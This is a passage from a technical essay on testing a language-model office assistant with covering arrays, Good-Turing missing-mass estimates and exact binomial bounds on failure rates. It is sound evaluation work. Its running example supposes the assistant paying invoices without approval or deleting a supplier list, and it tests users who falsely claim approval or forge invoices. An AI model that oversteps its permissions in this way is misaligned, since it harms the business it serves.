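*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 as the exact minimum array size for pairs. The other array sizes come from *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010). That paper gave a lower limit of 39 at strength 3, which *New Covering Array Numbers* (2017) raised to 40 for nine factors. An array for ten factors cannot be smaller. The standard online tables of best known sizes disappeared in 2025, when Colbourn retired and the university redesigned its website.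 Grömping keeps a copy and is programming the constructions behind them.

Each extra unit of strength roughly triples the number of rows. Extra values also add many rows. For ten factors at strength 2, the smallest known arrays have 6, 14, 24 and 36 rows for two, three, four and five values per factor. Extra factors add few rows. The array with 45 rows has room for twelve factors, so the evaluator could add two more without adding any rows. One of them might be the language model itself, because Bhardwaj points out that models differ in their tool-calling conventions. The array would then combine each model with every pair of the other conditions.

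### Combinations that cannot occur

Suppose the harness rejects batches of 30 invoices when the register times out. Test 7 in the small array is then impossible, but the evaluator can't simply delete it, because it is the only test that covers five other pairs that are still possible, such as a missing approval with an urgent request. Two replacement tests cover all five pairs. Both have no approval and an urgent request, but one has a register that times out and five invoices, while the other has a register that answers and 30 invoices. The array grows to ten rows.

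A greedy program avoids the problem by checking, each time it chooses a value, whether some permitted row still contains all the values chosen so far. It also removes impossible pairs from its list at the start. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rule about operating systems, browsers and networks excludes 2 of 36 settings, and nine rows cover every valid pair in the other 34.

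Some impossible pairs follow from rules about other pairs. If only managers can withdraw approvals, and managers can use only the main register, nobody can withdraw an approval in the backup register, even though no rule mentions that pair. Serra and colleagues derive such implied rules before they build an array. They also note that finding the smallest array for on/off factors goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method is fast in every case.

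For an agent, the evaluator should exclude only what the environment makes impossible. "Users never claim an approval they don't have" is not a reason to exclude a case, because it describes how users ought to behave, and the tests are partly meant to cover users who behave otherwise.

### The guarantee, and how many factors a failure needs

Suppose a combination of at most $t$ listed values makes the assistant fail every time, whatever values the other factors take. By definition, an array of strength $t$ has at least one row with that combination, so at least one test will trigger the failure. This guarantee assumes that the outcome is deterministic, that no other failure ends the run first and that the grader detects the failure. It doesn't cover failures that need more than $t$ values or an unlisted condition.

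Rick Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, studied how large $t$ should be for conventional software by counting the conditions behind reported failures, including 15 years of medical device recalls. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives the example of a two-factor failure, which occurred only when the altitude was set to 0 meters and the flow was below 2.2 liters per minute.

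According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Qin and colleagues summarize the results by saying that arrays of strength 2 can detect over 70% of faults and arrays of strength 3 about 90%. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* puts the share that pairs can reveal at 50% to 97%, depending on the investigation. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an archived NIST page, reports that the most factors involved in any failure ranged from four to six across six studies, but calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum of six for thousands of failure reports.

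If all failures involve at most $t$ factors, testing every combination of $t$ values is as good as testing everything. NIST therefore calls testing with $t$ from 4 to 6 "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it isn't guaranteed to find all defects. For the assistant, this would require 159 to 1,449 rows. The failure counts probably overrepresent simple failures, because a failure that needs seven conditions occurs rarely and is hard to diagnose when it does.

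An evaluator can also measure what share of the possible combinations an existing test suite covers. Qin and colleagues studied 295,624 suites for eight open-source projects and concluded that this share is a valid predictor of the faults a suite will find. This result is more encouraging than the mixed results for code coverage, but it also comes from conventional software.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for language-model agents. The rule may well hold for the harness, which is ordinary code whose conditions usually test only one or two variables. That reasoning doesn't extend to the model, where each new token can depend on every earlier token in the conversation, so a failure might depend on two conditions or on twenty small details of phrasing.

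The nearest research does not measure how many conditions it takes to make an agent break a rule. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) divides a model's sensitivity to rewording into effects that involve few, a moderate number or many words or phrases in the prompt, and compares these effects across model sizes and types. The effects are changes in output, which may or may not be failures. *TestifAI* (2026) estimates how well classifiers withstand all combinations of three or four disturbances to their input, and reports very small estimation errors on four image tasks and one language task.

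An evaluator could find out which factors are involved in a failure by starting from a setting that fails and changing one factor at a time back to its ordinary value. If the failure becomes rarer, that factor was involved. With ten factors and 29 runs for each change, this takes 290 runs per failure.

### Covering the order of events

A covering array ignores the order of events, which can matter. For example, an assistant should pay the new amount on an invoice only if the manager approves it after the supplier changes it. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) gives the standard remedy, a sequence covering array. This is a set of event sequences in which any $t$ events occur in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) credits the idea to Kuhn and Higdon and traces it to work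 from 2009.

Suppose the tester can trigger four events during a run. The manager approves the invoice ("approval"), the register fails for ten calls ("outage"), the supplier changes the amount ("change"), and the harness replaces the conversation with a summary ("summary"). Four events have 24 orders, but six are enough for strength 3:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
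| 1 | approval | outage | change | summary |
| 2 | outage | approval | summary | change |
| 3 | change | approval | summary | outage |
| 4 | change | outage | summary | approval |
| 5 | summary | approval | change | outage |
| 6 | summary | outage | change | approval |

Any three of these events have six possible orders, and each order occurs in exactly one test. Only test 1 has approval, change and summary in that order, which is dangerous because the summary might keep the word "approved" and lose the new amount. Arrays like this one, which cover each order exactly once, are called perfect, and *A group-based structure for perfect sequence covering arrays* (2022) studies how to build them. Covering both orders of every pair of events takes only two tests for any number of events, because the second test can run the first in reverse.

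Some sequences of events are impossible. For example, a manager cannot withdraw an approval before giving it. An event may also need to happen twice, as when the payment tool fails both before and after the approval. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes variants for both situations. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* goes further and defines the sequences to cover with automata, simple machines that recognize patterns in a sequence. One automaton might recognize any run in which the register fails between the assistant's check and its payment.

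Researchers have already used sequence covering arrays to test language models, though in a simpler setting. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used them to reorder the answer options in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Reordering the options doesn't change which answer is right, so a model that changes its answer has made at least one mistake. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that relatively few reorderings revealed numerous problems in GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model is now several generations old, and the tests varied only the order of text within one prompt. The design suits multiple-choice questions particularly well because four options have exactly 24 orders, whereas a user's request to an office assistant has no fixed list of variants.

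### Repeats for an agent that fails only sometimes

The guarantee above assumed that a triggering combination always causes the failure. If it does so only with probability $q$, the earlier formula for at least one failure in many runs gives the number of repeats $m$ that the evaluator needs for a 95% chance of seeing it:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)},$$

which is 29 runs for $q$ = 10% and 299 runs for $q$ = 1%.

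The simplest way to budget runs is to multiply rows by repeats. The 14-row array of strength 2 then requires 406 runs at a failure probability of 10% and 4,186 at 1%. The array of strength 3 requires 1,305 and 13,455 runs, respectively. At $5 a run, the cost ranges from about $2,000 to $67,000.

This overstates what is needed to test pairs in the larger array, because each pair occurs there with all three values of any third factor, and therefore in at least three rows. Ten repeats per row give every pair at least 30 runs. In general, an array of strength $s$ contains every combination of $t$ values at least $v^{s-t}$ times. The following budgets each give at least a 95% chance of revealing a pair that fails 10% of the time.

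| Strength | Rows | Repeats per row | Total runs | Chance of revealing a trio that fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 29 | 406 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 45 | 10 | 450 | at least 65% |
| 4 | 159 | 4 | 636 | at least 72% |

Moving from strength 2 to strength 3 takes only 44 more runs and gives substantial protection against failures that occur only when three conditions combine. When an agent's behavior is random, it is usually better to run more rows with fewer repeats of each.

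Randomness also reduces the advantage of arrays over randomly drawn settings. The advantage is large for a deterministic program, since 14 random settings would miss about 78 of the 405 pairs on average. But if a faulty pair causes failure in 10% of the runs that contain it, 406 runs with random settings reveal any given faulty pair with probability 98.9%. Repeating the array's 14 rows 29 times gives only 95% for a pair that occurs in a single row, because other pairs occur in more than one row and are therefore tested more often.

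The evaluator can fix this by shuffling the labels before each repetition, so that, for example, "times out" takes the place of "slow". Kokkala and colleagues note that permuting the values within a column gives an equivalent array. With independent random shuffles, the chance of revealing a given pair rises to about 99%, and every pair still gets at least 29 runs. If some combinations are impossible, shuffling can reintroduce them, so the program has to generate a new array for each repetition.

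These probabilities apply to one faulty pair at a time. Repeating the 14 rows 86 times, for 1,204 runs, is enough for a 95% chance of revealing every faulty pair, even if all 405 are faulty. If no run fails, that is evidence against any listed pair having a failure probability of 10% or more. It doesn't show how often users will encounter a failure, because the array gives rare and common settings equal weight. Bounding that rate requires runs drawn from the usage distribution.

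### Arrays for open-ended tool use

All of this depends on a handwritten list of factors, which can have gaps just as a list of tools can. The evaluator who chose the assistant's ten factors might not have thought of an invoice whose payment link comes from another email thread.

Text is harder to cover because users can express a single value in the array, such as "claims approval", in countless ways, and the assistant might resist most but not all of them. Using the same sentence in all 29 repeats tests only that wording. Writing a new sentence for each repeat gives better evidence, and $q$ is then an average over the wordings that the method of writing them tends to produce.

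Researchers have tried to construct lists of values where none exist. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method that divides a model's latent space (a numerical map of possible inputs) into regions and covers combinations of them. Another method, DeepCT, covers combinations of neuron activity inside the network. According to the survey, this may take a lot of computation for large models. It would also be hard to tell which neurons matter for a rule about invoices.

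The agent also creates many of the conditions it meets later. In the month-end failure described earlier, the assistant's own calls filled up the conversation until the harness summarized it. A row of the array sets the starting conditions for a run, but two runs from the same row can be in different states by call 50, so covering every pair of starting conditions does not guarantee covering every pair that can arise during a run.

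An evaluator can answer these objections by leaving the agent's behavior open and using the array only for the environment, whose settings the test software controls. Testers of cloud systems face a similar problem, because a service may run in many environments. *Test Plan Generation for Live Testing of Cloud Services* (2025) treats each service instance along a chain of calls as a factor and the environments selected for it as its values. It lets testers cover every environment at least once, every pair of environments, or every full combination.

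The evaluator could claim that the assistant faced every pair of listed environment settings at least 29 times, whatever it chose to do. This is weaker than covering the assistant's behavior, but the evaluator can check it against the log. The check is necessary because a setting may have no effect. If the tester schedules a register outage for call 20 and the assistant pays at call 12, the run should not count toward any pair that includes the outage. Triggering the outage when the assistant takes a particular action, such as first asking to check the register, makes this less likely. If the assistant pays without checking the register, the outage still never happens, but the grader would catch the payment if no approval existed.

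## Estimating how much behaviour the tests have not yet shown

Checklists and covering arrays contain only what somebody thought to put in them. An evaluator can instead collect runs first, sort them into classes of similar behavior, and estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next run falls outside every class seen so far. If class $c$ has probability $p_c$, this is

$$M_0=\sum_{c\ \text{not yet seen}}p_c.$$

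The evaluator knows neither the unseen classes nor their probabilities, but can estimate the sum by counting the classes that have appeared exactly once.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, users of the Enigma cipher machine picked three-letter sequences from a book that listed them in random order. The book tended to open at the same places, such as a page with a creased binding, so some sequences recurred. Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be one already seen. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why the method works, but Good later forgot it.

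One simple argument goes as follows. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 independent runs of the office assistant, with tasks drawn from the January log. Set one run aside and check whether its class appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, that run would have been a surprise to anyone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when the class contains a single run. Repeat the check for every run, and the share of surprises is the number of classes seen once, $f_1$, divided by the number of runs, $n$:

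$$\hat M_0=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 40 classes appear exactly once, the estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%, so the evaluator can expect a new class about once in every 25 further runs. Strictly, this estimates the chance of a new class after 999 runs, which is slightly higher than the chance after 1,000. McAllester and Schapire prove that the average error from this difference is at most $1/n$, or 0.1 percentage points here.

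Many classes can remain unseen even when the missing mass is small. In the earlier path-score example, 300 runs found about two-thirds of the estimated paths, 20 of them only once. The estimated missing mass is just 20/300, or 6.7%, because the unseen paths are rare. The true share of paths found may also be lower than two-thirds. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula behind that estimate to musical repertoires, points out that it gives a minimum for the number of unseen classes.

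The counts also help with budgeting. A related formula by Good and Toulmin, which Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, predicts how many new classes $tn$ further runs will show:

$$t f_1-t^2 f_2+t^3 f_3-\dots,$$

where $f_2$ is the number of classes seen twice, and so on. With 40 classes seen once and 20 seen twice, 100 more runs ($t$ = 0.1) should show about 3.8 new classes. At $5 a run, that is about $130 per class. The formula can become unstable when $t$ is greater than 1, so it is a poor guide to anything beyond doubling the number of runs.

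### How far off the estimate can be

McAllester and Schapire prove an upper limit that holds whatever the probabilities of the classes are. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$M_0\le\frac{f_1}{n}+(2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the second term is 4.56 × 0.064, or 29 percentage points, so the estimate of 4% has an upper limit of 33%. Shrinking the margin to one point would take about 850,000 runs and cost more than $4 million.

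Later results are tighter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the estimate to facts that occur once in a model's training data, quotes a two-sided limit by McAllester and Ortiz that works out to 16 points at this size. Chang and colleagues recommend an approximation based on the normal distribution, with a margin of

$$\pm\,1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}}{n}.$$

| Method | Upper limit for an estimate of 4% | When it holds |
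|---|---|---|
| McAllester and Schapire | 33% | For any class probabilities |
| McAllester and Ortiz | 20% | For any class probabilities |
| Normal approximation | 5.8% | Approximately, if enough classes appear once or twice |

The approximation performed well in most of Chang and colleagues' simulations, but it fails when no class appears exactly once or twice. The interval then shrinks to zero, which would imply certainty that the tests have shown everything. For small counts, Chang and colleagues use an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which in this case gives an upper limit of 0.37% for 1,000 runs.

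The evaluator can also get a firm limit with a narrower margin by splitting the 1,000 runs into two halves in advance, listing the classes seen in one half, and counting how many runs in the other half fall outside the list. If 36 of the 500 do, that is an ordinary proportion with a 95% upper limit just under 10%. The missing mass can only shrink as runs accumulate, so the limit also holds for all 1,000 runs together.

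### Software testing as species discovery

A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software and watches for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the software and whether the software crashes. If no input has caused a crash so far, any crash would belong to an unseen species, so the probability that the next input causes one is at most the missing mass. Böhme calls the remaining chance of a bug the residual risk.

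Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a missing mass of 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million. AFL also displays the time since the last new path, which would have misled anyone who used it to judge progress. It was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours, although new paths had become about nine times rarer. The total number of paths was harder to estimate. The estimate was about 6,370 at 12 hours but 5,408 at the end of the week, when the fuzzer had found 5,392.

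To apply this reasoning to the office assistant, the evaluator has to make the grader's verdict part of each run's class. Otherwise a run with an unapproved payment could fall in the same class as hundreds of proper ones. Even then, the missing mass, at about 4%, gives only a loose limit on the payment failure rate. If none of the 1,000 runs breaks the rule, the earlier formula for at least one failure rules out rates above 0.3% at 95% confidence. The missing mass is more useful for behavior that nobody has written a rule about, such as deleting old mail.

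The formula can give a probability above 1 when one run shows several classes, such as lines of code or pairs of consecutive tool calls. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a first test that reaches 23 pieces of code. All 23 have appeared once in one run, so the formula gives a "probability" of 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one class seen in no other run. In a 24-hour test of the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code had appeared once, but in only 59 inputs. When the researchers ran the same total number of inputs again, 58 reached new code. Across eight programs, the corrected method's median error was one-fifth that of the usual method. The correction also matters for agents, because a run of 200 tool calls can easily contain a dozen classes not seen before.

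### Testers who follow up on what they find

The Good-Turing argument needs every run to come from the same distribution. Many fuzzers deliberately violate this by keeping inputs that reached new code and trying variations of them. Böhme's 2018 experiments suggested that the estimates were still reasonably accurate, but Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimates are systematically and substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who stops testing when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer. The estimates are too low because the chance of triggering an error rises as the fuzzer gets closer to it, but the estimate still includes millions of earlier inputs that had almost no chance of triggering it.

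The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the evaluator repeats once each of the 40 tasks that produced a one-off behavior. In 30 cases the assistant shows the same odd behavior, and in 10 it does something familiar. Only 10 classes now contain a single run, so the formula gives 10/1,040, or about 1%. The estimate has fallen by three-quarters, although the assistant is the same and the evaluator has tried no new tasks.

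Böhme and colleagues developed corrections for fuzzers. One makes a separate estimate for each saved input, then averages the estimates, weighting each one by how often the fuzzer picks that input. More simply, an evaluator of agents can follow up on anything interesting but calculate the missing mass only from the original 1,000 runs.

### Deciding which runs are alike

So far the classes have been given, but for an agent somebody has to choose them, and the result depends heavily on the choice. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) separates the variety of tools an agent uses from the variety of orders in which it takes its steps. Classifying runs by order can produce far more classes than classifying them by the tools used. In the training runs that *ISE* (2026) generates for computer-operating agents, an average run makes 29 tool calls and uses about five of 16 tools.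 There are 4,368 ways to choose five tools from 16, but about $2\times10^{20}$ sequences of 29 calls using five given tools.

Suppose the evaluator sorts the assistant's 1,000 runs in both ways:

| Two runs are alike if they | Classes seen | Seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| use the same set of tools | 85 | 6 | 0.6% |
| call the same tools in the same order | 790 | 740 | 74% |

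Testing is almost finished if runs are classed by the set of tools they use, but has barely started if they are classed by the order of calls. Both estimates are correct, because the next run will very probably use a familiar set of tools in an order that no test has shown. Splitting classes more finely can never lower the missing mass, because every part of an unseen class is also unseen. The estimate is 0% if all runs are in one class and 100% if every transcript is its own class. An evaluator who picks the classes after looking at the runs can therefore get almost any number, so the claim should include the rule for sorting runs, along with the property and the usage distribution.

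Neither way of sorting runs would have helped with the month-end failure, in which the assistant paid an invoice long after checking its approval. Many compliant runs use the same set of tools, and although the order of calls would be new, so would the order in three-quarters of harmless runs. For the payment rule, it makes more sense to sort runs by the approval's state when the assistant pays (granted, pending or absent), the number of calls since it last checked (under 10, 10 to 50, or more), and whether the harness summarized the conversation between the check and the payment. With one more class for runs without a payment, that makes 19 classes. This requires some of the listing that the method was meant to avoid, but a run in a new class now differs from earlier runs in a way that is relevant to the rule.

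Evaluators can also use software to sort runs into groups. An embedding turns a run into a list of numbers, so that similar runs lie close together and form clusters. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses embeddings of coding agents' runs to choose a representative subset of benchmark tasks. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help simplify the records of a hacking agent, then builds a diagram of the agent's strategies from them. Both papers group behavior for other purposes, but an evaluator could count their groups in the same way.

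If the evaluator sorts runs automatically, using clusters fitted to the same 1,000 runs, setting one run aside no longer works as a test, because that run helped to draw the cluster boundaries. Fitting the clusters to a separate batch avoids this. A model that labels runs can also be inconsistent. If it gives each of 20 ordinary runs a label that it never uses again, the estimate rises by two percentage points. If it gives a strange run a familiar label, the strange behavior is not counted.

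### Uses with language models

Most recent applications concern single answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) groups a model's answers to one question by meaning. Counting only the meanings seen so far can understate the model's uncertainty, so the method adjusts for the estimated missing mass. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model could produce beyond those it has already produced. It smooths the estimate because the unsmoothed version varies too much from sample to sample.

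Vipulanandan and colleagues use an example to show how little a small sample can support. A model answers the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times. The answers have six meanings, three of which appear only once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. That is close to the true value they assume, 21%, but if four of the 15 answers had been one-offs, the estimate would have been 27%. They also assume that each of the three one-off answers has a probability of 13% to 15%, so none of them is rare. Their correction pulls estimates that rest heavily on one-off observations toward 50%, but in this example it raises the estimate only from 20.0% to 20.4%. Evaluators who run each agent task 15 times face the same problem and would do better to pool runs across tasks.

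No one seems to have published a missing-mass estimate for complete agent runs, with or without a margin of error. The closest is Bhardwaj's path score, which estimates the share of paths already seen rather than the probability of a new one.

### Rare, harmful and hostile behavior

A class seen once no longer counts as missing, but one run hardly tests it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on machine-learning systems that interpret sensor data, therefore sets a minimum number of examples per class and estimates the probability that a new example belongs to a class with fewer. By an extension of Turing's method, classes seen exactly once have a combined probability of about $2f_2/n$. With 20 classes seen twice, this is about 4%. Adding the 4% for unseen classes gives about an 8% chance that the assistant's next run will belong to a class with at most one earlier example.

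The estimate doesn't measure severity. The unseen 4% might be only unusual ways to schedule a meeting, or it might include deleting the supplier list. Reading the 40 one-off runs helps somewhat. If two of them did real damage, setting runs aside one at a time gives an estimated 2/1,000 chance that the next run will be both new and damaging. If none did, there could still be a damaging class of behaviour too rare to have appeared.

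The estimate also applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. If 1 in 2,000 requests in the January log includes a forged invoice, the behavior that forgeries trigger adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the missing mass. That behavior could appear in every run if an attacker added a forgery to every request.

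## Bounding a failure rate from complete runs

The missing mass concerns behavior that nobody has seen yet. When the evaluator can already describe a failure, such as an unapproved payment, it is more direct to count how often it happens. Statistical model checking turns that count into a limit on the failure probability. For the office assistant, it has five steps:

1. Write the property as a yes-or-no condition with a time limit. Here, the assistant makes no payment without a matching approval within 200 tool calls.
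2. Choose the tolerated failure probability, the confidence level and the number of runs before starting.
3. For each run, draw a task at random from the January log, restore fresh copies of the mailbox, files, ledger and approval register, and let the assistant work until it stops or reaches 200 calls.
4. Have the grader compare the ledger with the register and record a pass or a failure.
5. Count the failures and compute an upper limit on the failure probability.

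The calculation in step 5 uses only the number of runs and the number of failures. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that their recommended methods work regardless of the system's internal dynamics. The $10^{216}$ possible sequences of tool names therefore don't increase the number of runs needed, although long runs cost more. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes, and real tests often violate both assumptions.

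Few researchers have applied such methods to language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues list probabilistic properties as a research gap and suggest one that resembles the payment rule: the probability that an agent accesses data without first authenticating should be below 0.01.

### From clean runs to an upper limit

Suppose $n$ runs include $x$ failures. The exact binomial method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, finds the failure rate $p_U$ at which a result this good or better would have probability $\delta$:

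$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. If the true rate were higher than $p_U$, the evaluator would see so few failures less than 5% of the time. (A two-sided interval allows an error of $\delta/2$ at each end. The assistant's claim has only an upper limit, so the whole 5% can go there.)

When no run fails, only one term of the sum remains, and the equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n=\delta$. Solving for $n$ gives $n\ge\ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$, the same formula we used earlier to choose the number of repeats for a covering array. Here it gives the number of runs without a failure needed to show that the failure rate is at most $p$.

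Because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to −3, the upper limit after $n$ clean runs is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Many tools use a simpler formula, which Okamoto proved in 1959 and Hoeffding later generalized. The probability that the observed failure rate is below the true one by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so the evaluator needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

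When no run fails, the margin $\varepsilon$ can be no larger than the tolerated failure rate. Reducing that rate tenfold then requires 100 times as many runs, compared with about ten times as many for the exact method. The table gives the number of runs required at 95% confidence. The costs are for the exact method and use Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 per run.

| Failure rate to show | Clean runs, exact | Rule of three | Clean runs, Okamoto | Cost, exact method |
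|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 | 14,979 | $1,500 to $4,500 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 1,497,867 | $15,000 to $45,000 |
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | $15 million to $45 million |

Okamoto's formula does less badly when failures are common. It needs 18,445 runs to estimate any probability to within one percentage point, while Budde and colleagues calculate that the exact method needs at most 9,701. They advise against using Okamoto's formula for probabilities at all.

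Costs vary widely with the task. In Bhardwaj's experiments, an average trial cost a third of a cent or less, so 2,995 runs would cost at most about $10. Running time can also be a constraint. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulated population in which a language model controlled one member. Each simulation needed 61 calls to the model. Twenty simulations took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without a language model. At that speed, 2,995 runs would take about 15 days on the same machine.

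To be likely to pass a test that allows no failures, an assistant needs a failure rate well below the claimed limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the assistant fails in 1 of 2,000 runs, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1 in 58,000. An evaluator who expects an occasional failure can instead plan a longer test for the same limit, allowing one failure in 4,742 runs or two in 6,294.

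The evaluator has to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose the evaluator plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,742 runs, hoping to see no more failures. This gives the assistant a second chance to pass, so an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 runs would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Why approximate intervals fail for rare failures

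Textbooks usually teach a different interval, based on the normal distribution. If $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

When no run fails, $\hat p$ is zero and the interval has zero width, as it does for the missing mass. Even with only ten runs, the interval would be 0% to 0%.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and many evaluators each make 1,000 runs. About 37% of them see no failures and compute an interval that contains only zero. A very small number see six or more failures and get an interval entirely above the true rate. Only 63% of these nominal 95% intervals contain the true rate.

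Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the confidence level promises, whatever that value is. Methods based on the normal approximation do this only on average over all possible failure rates, and rates near zero are among the worst cases. In one example, an outcome with probability 1 in 1,000 determines the average reward. With 500 runs, nominal 95% intervals contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is the probability that the rare outcome occurs at least once in 500 runs.

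The Wilson interval, a popular improvement, avoids the zero width but also does not guarantee its stated coverage. With 1,000 runs and a true failure rate of 1 in 6,000, it contains the true rate only 85% of the time. It misses because its lower limit is too high whenever a failure occurs, which matters little for a claim that needs only an upper limit. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval for everyday verdicts and the exact interval for formal guarantees.

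Software for statistical model checking often uses unsound methods by default. Budde and colleagues found that five of eight tools computed probabilities soundly when the number of runs was fixed, but only two of ten did when the tool decided how many runs to make. A common procedure in the second setting recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with the exact interval, because the interval's width depends on the failures seen so far, and the tool is more likely to stop after a misleading stretch of results.

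Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, in *PyDSMC*, present a tool for agents controlled by neural networks, such as simulated robots and game players. They tested it on agents trained by reinforcement learning, not on language models. PyDSMC offers the exact interval as an option, but its default is the normal interval, which needed about half as many runs in their experiments. One agent had to cross a grid while avoiding moving obstacles. PyDSMC treated its collision probability as settled after 1,000 runs and printed an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. If those runs contained no collision, the exact two-sided interval would extend to 0.37%.

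The difference between the normal and exact intervals shrinks as failures accumulate. For a simulated running robot, the tool estimated a 0.9% chance of ending with a negative score, which fits 18 such runs in 2,000. The normal interval was 0.49% to 1.31%, and the exact one would be 0.53% to 1.42%. An evaluator who expects dozens of failures can use either, but safety tests usually produce few failures or none.

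### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

An evaluator who wants to stop early needs a method designed for it. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two failure rates, a good one $p_0$ and an unacceptable one $p_1$. After $n$ runs with $x$ failures, the evaluator computes

$$\Lambda=x\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(n-x)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

A failure raises this total and a clean run lowers it. The assistant passes when the total falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$ and fails when it rises to $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$. $\alpha$ is approximately the chance of failing an assistant with the good rate, and $\beta$ is approximately the chance of passing one with the unacceptable rate.

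Suppose $p_0$ is 1 in 10,000, $p_1$ is 1 in 1,000, and both error chances are 5%. The boundaries are then −2.94 and +2.94. Each clean run subtracts 0.0009, so the assistant passes after 3,270 runs if none fails. A failure adds 2.30, which takes 2,557 clean runs to cancel. The assistant fails if a second failure follows an early first one within about 1,800 runs.

A fixed-size test that keeps both errors within 5% needs 6,294 runs and allows two failures. The sequential test uses about 4,200 runs on average if the assistant has the good rate, and about 2,500 if it has the unacceptable rate. The sequential test gives no guarantee for rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, where it may return either verdict. Budde and colleagues therefore consider it sound only if the evaluator treats this range as part of the stated tolerance.

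Bhardwaj tested a version of this procedure for detecting whether an agent got worse after a change. The experiments consisted of 7,605 trials and cost $227. They used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of a fixed 100.

The saving depended on every agent passing every trial. Each trial therefore moved the total by the same amount, and the test always stopped at 22 trials. An agent with occasional failures would need more. The experiment also could not show whether the test catches a falling success rate, because no success rate fell. By the exact method, 22 clean runs only rule out failure rates above 12.7% at 95% confidence. That may be enough to notice that an update has broken something, but it is far too few runs to show that the assistant meets its limit of 1 in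 1,000.

The trials were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, and Bhardwaj says that the evaluation did not include agents that take hundreds of steps. Wald's formula works just as well for long runs if they are independent, but the 78% figure can't be used to predict how much it would save on them.

Bhardwaj also compared summaries of the agents' behavior, such as token counts and response patterns. With these "fingerprints", the test detected behavioral differences 86% of the time, even though all trials had passed. The test can alert an evaluator to a change in behavior, but the change may not break any rule, and finding no change does not bound the rate of unapproved payments.

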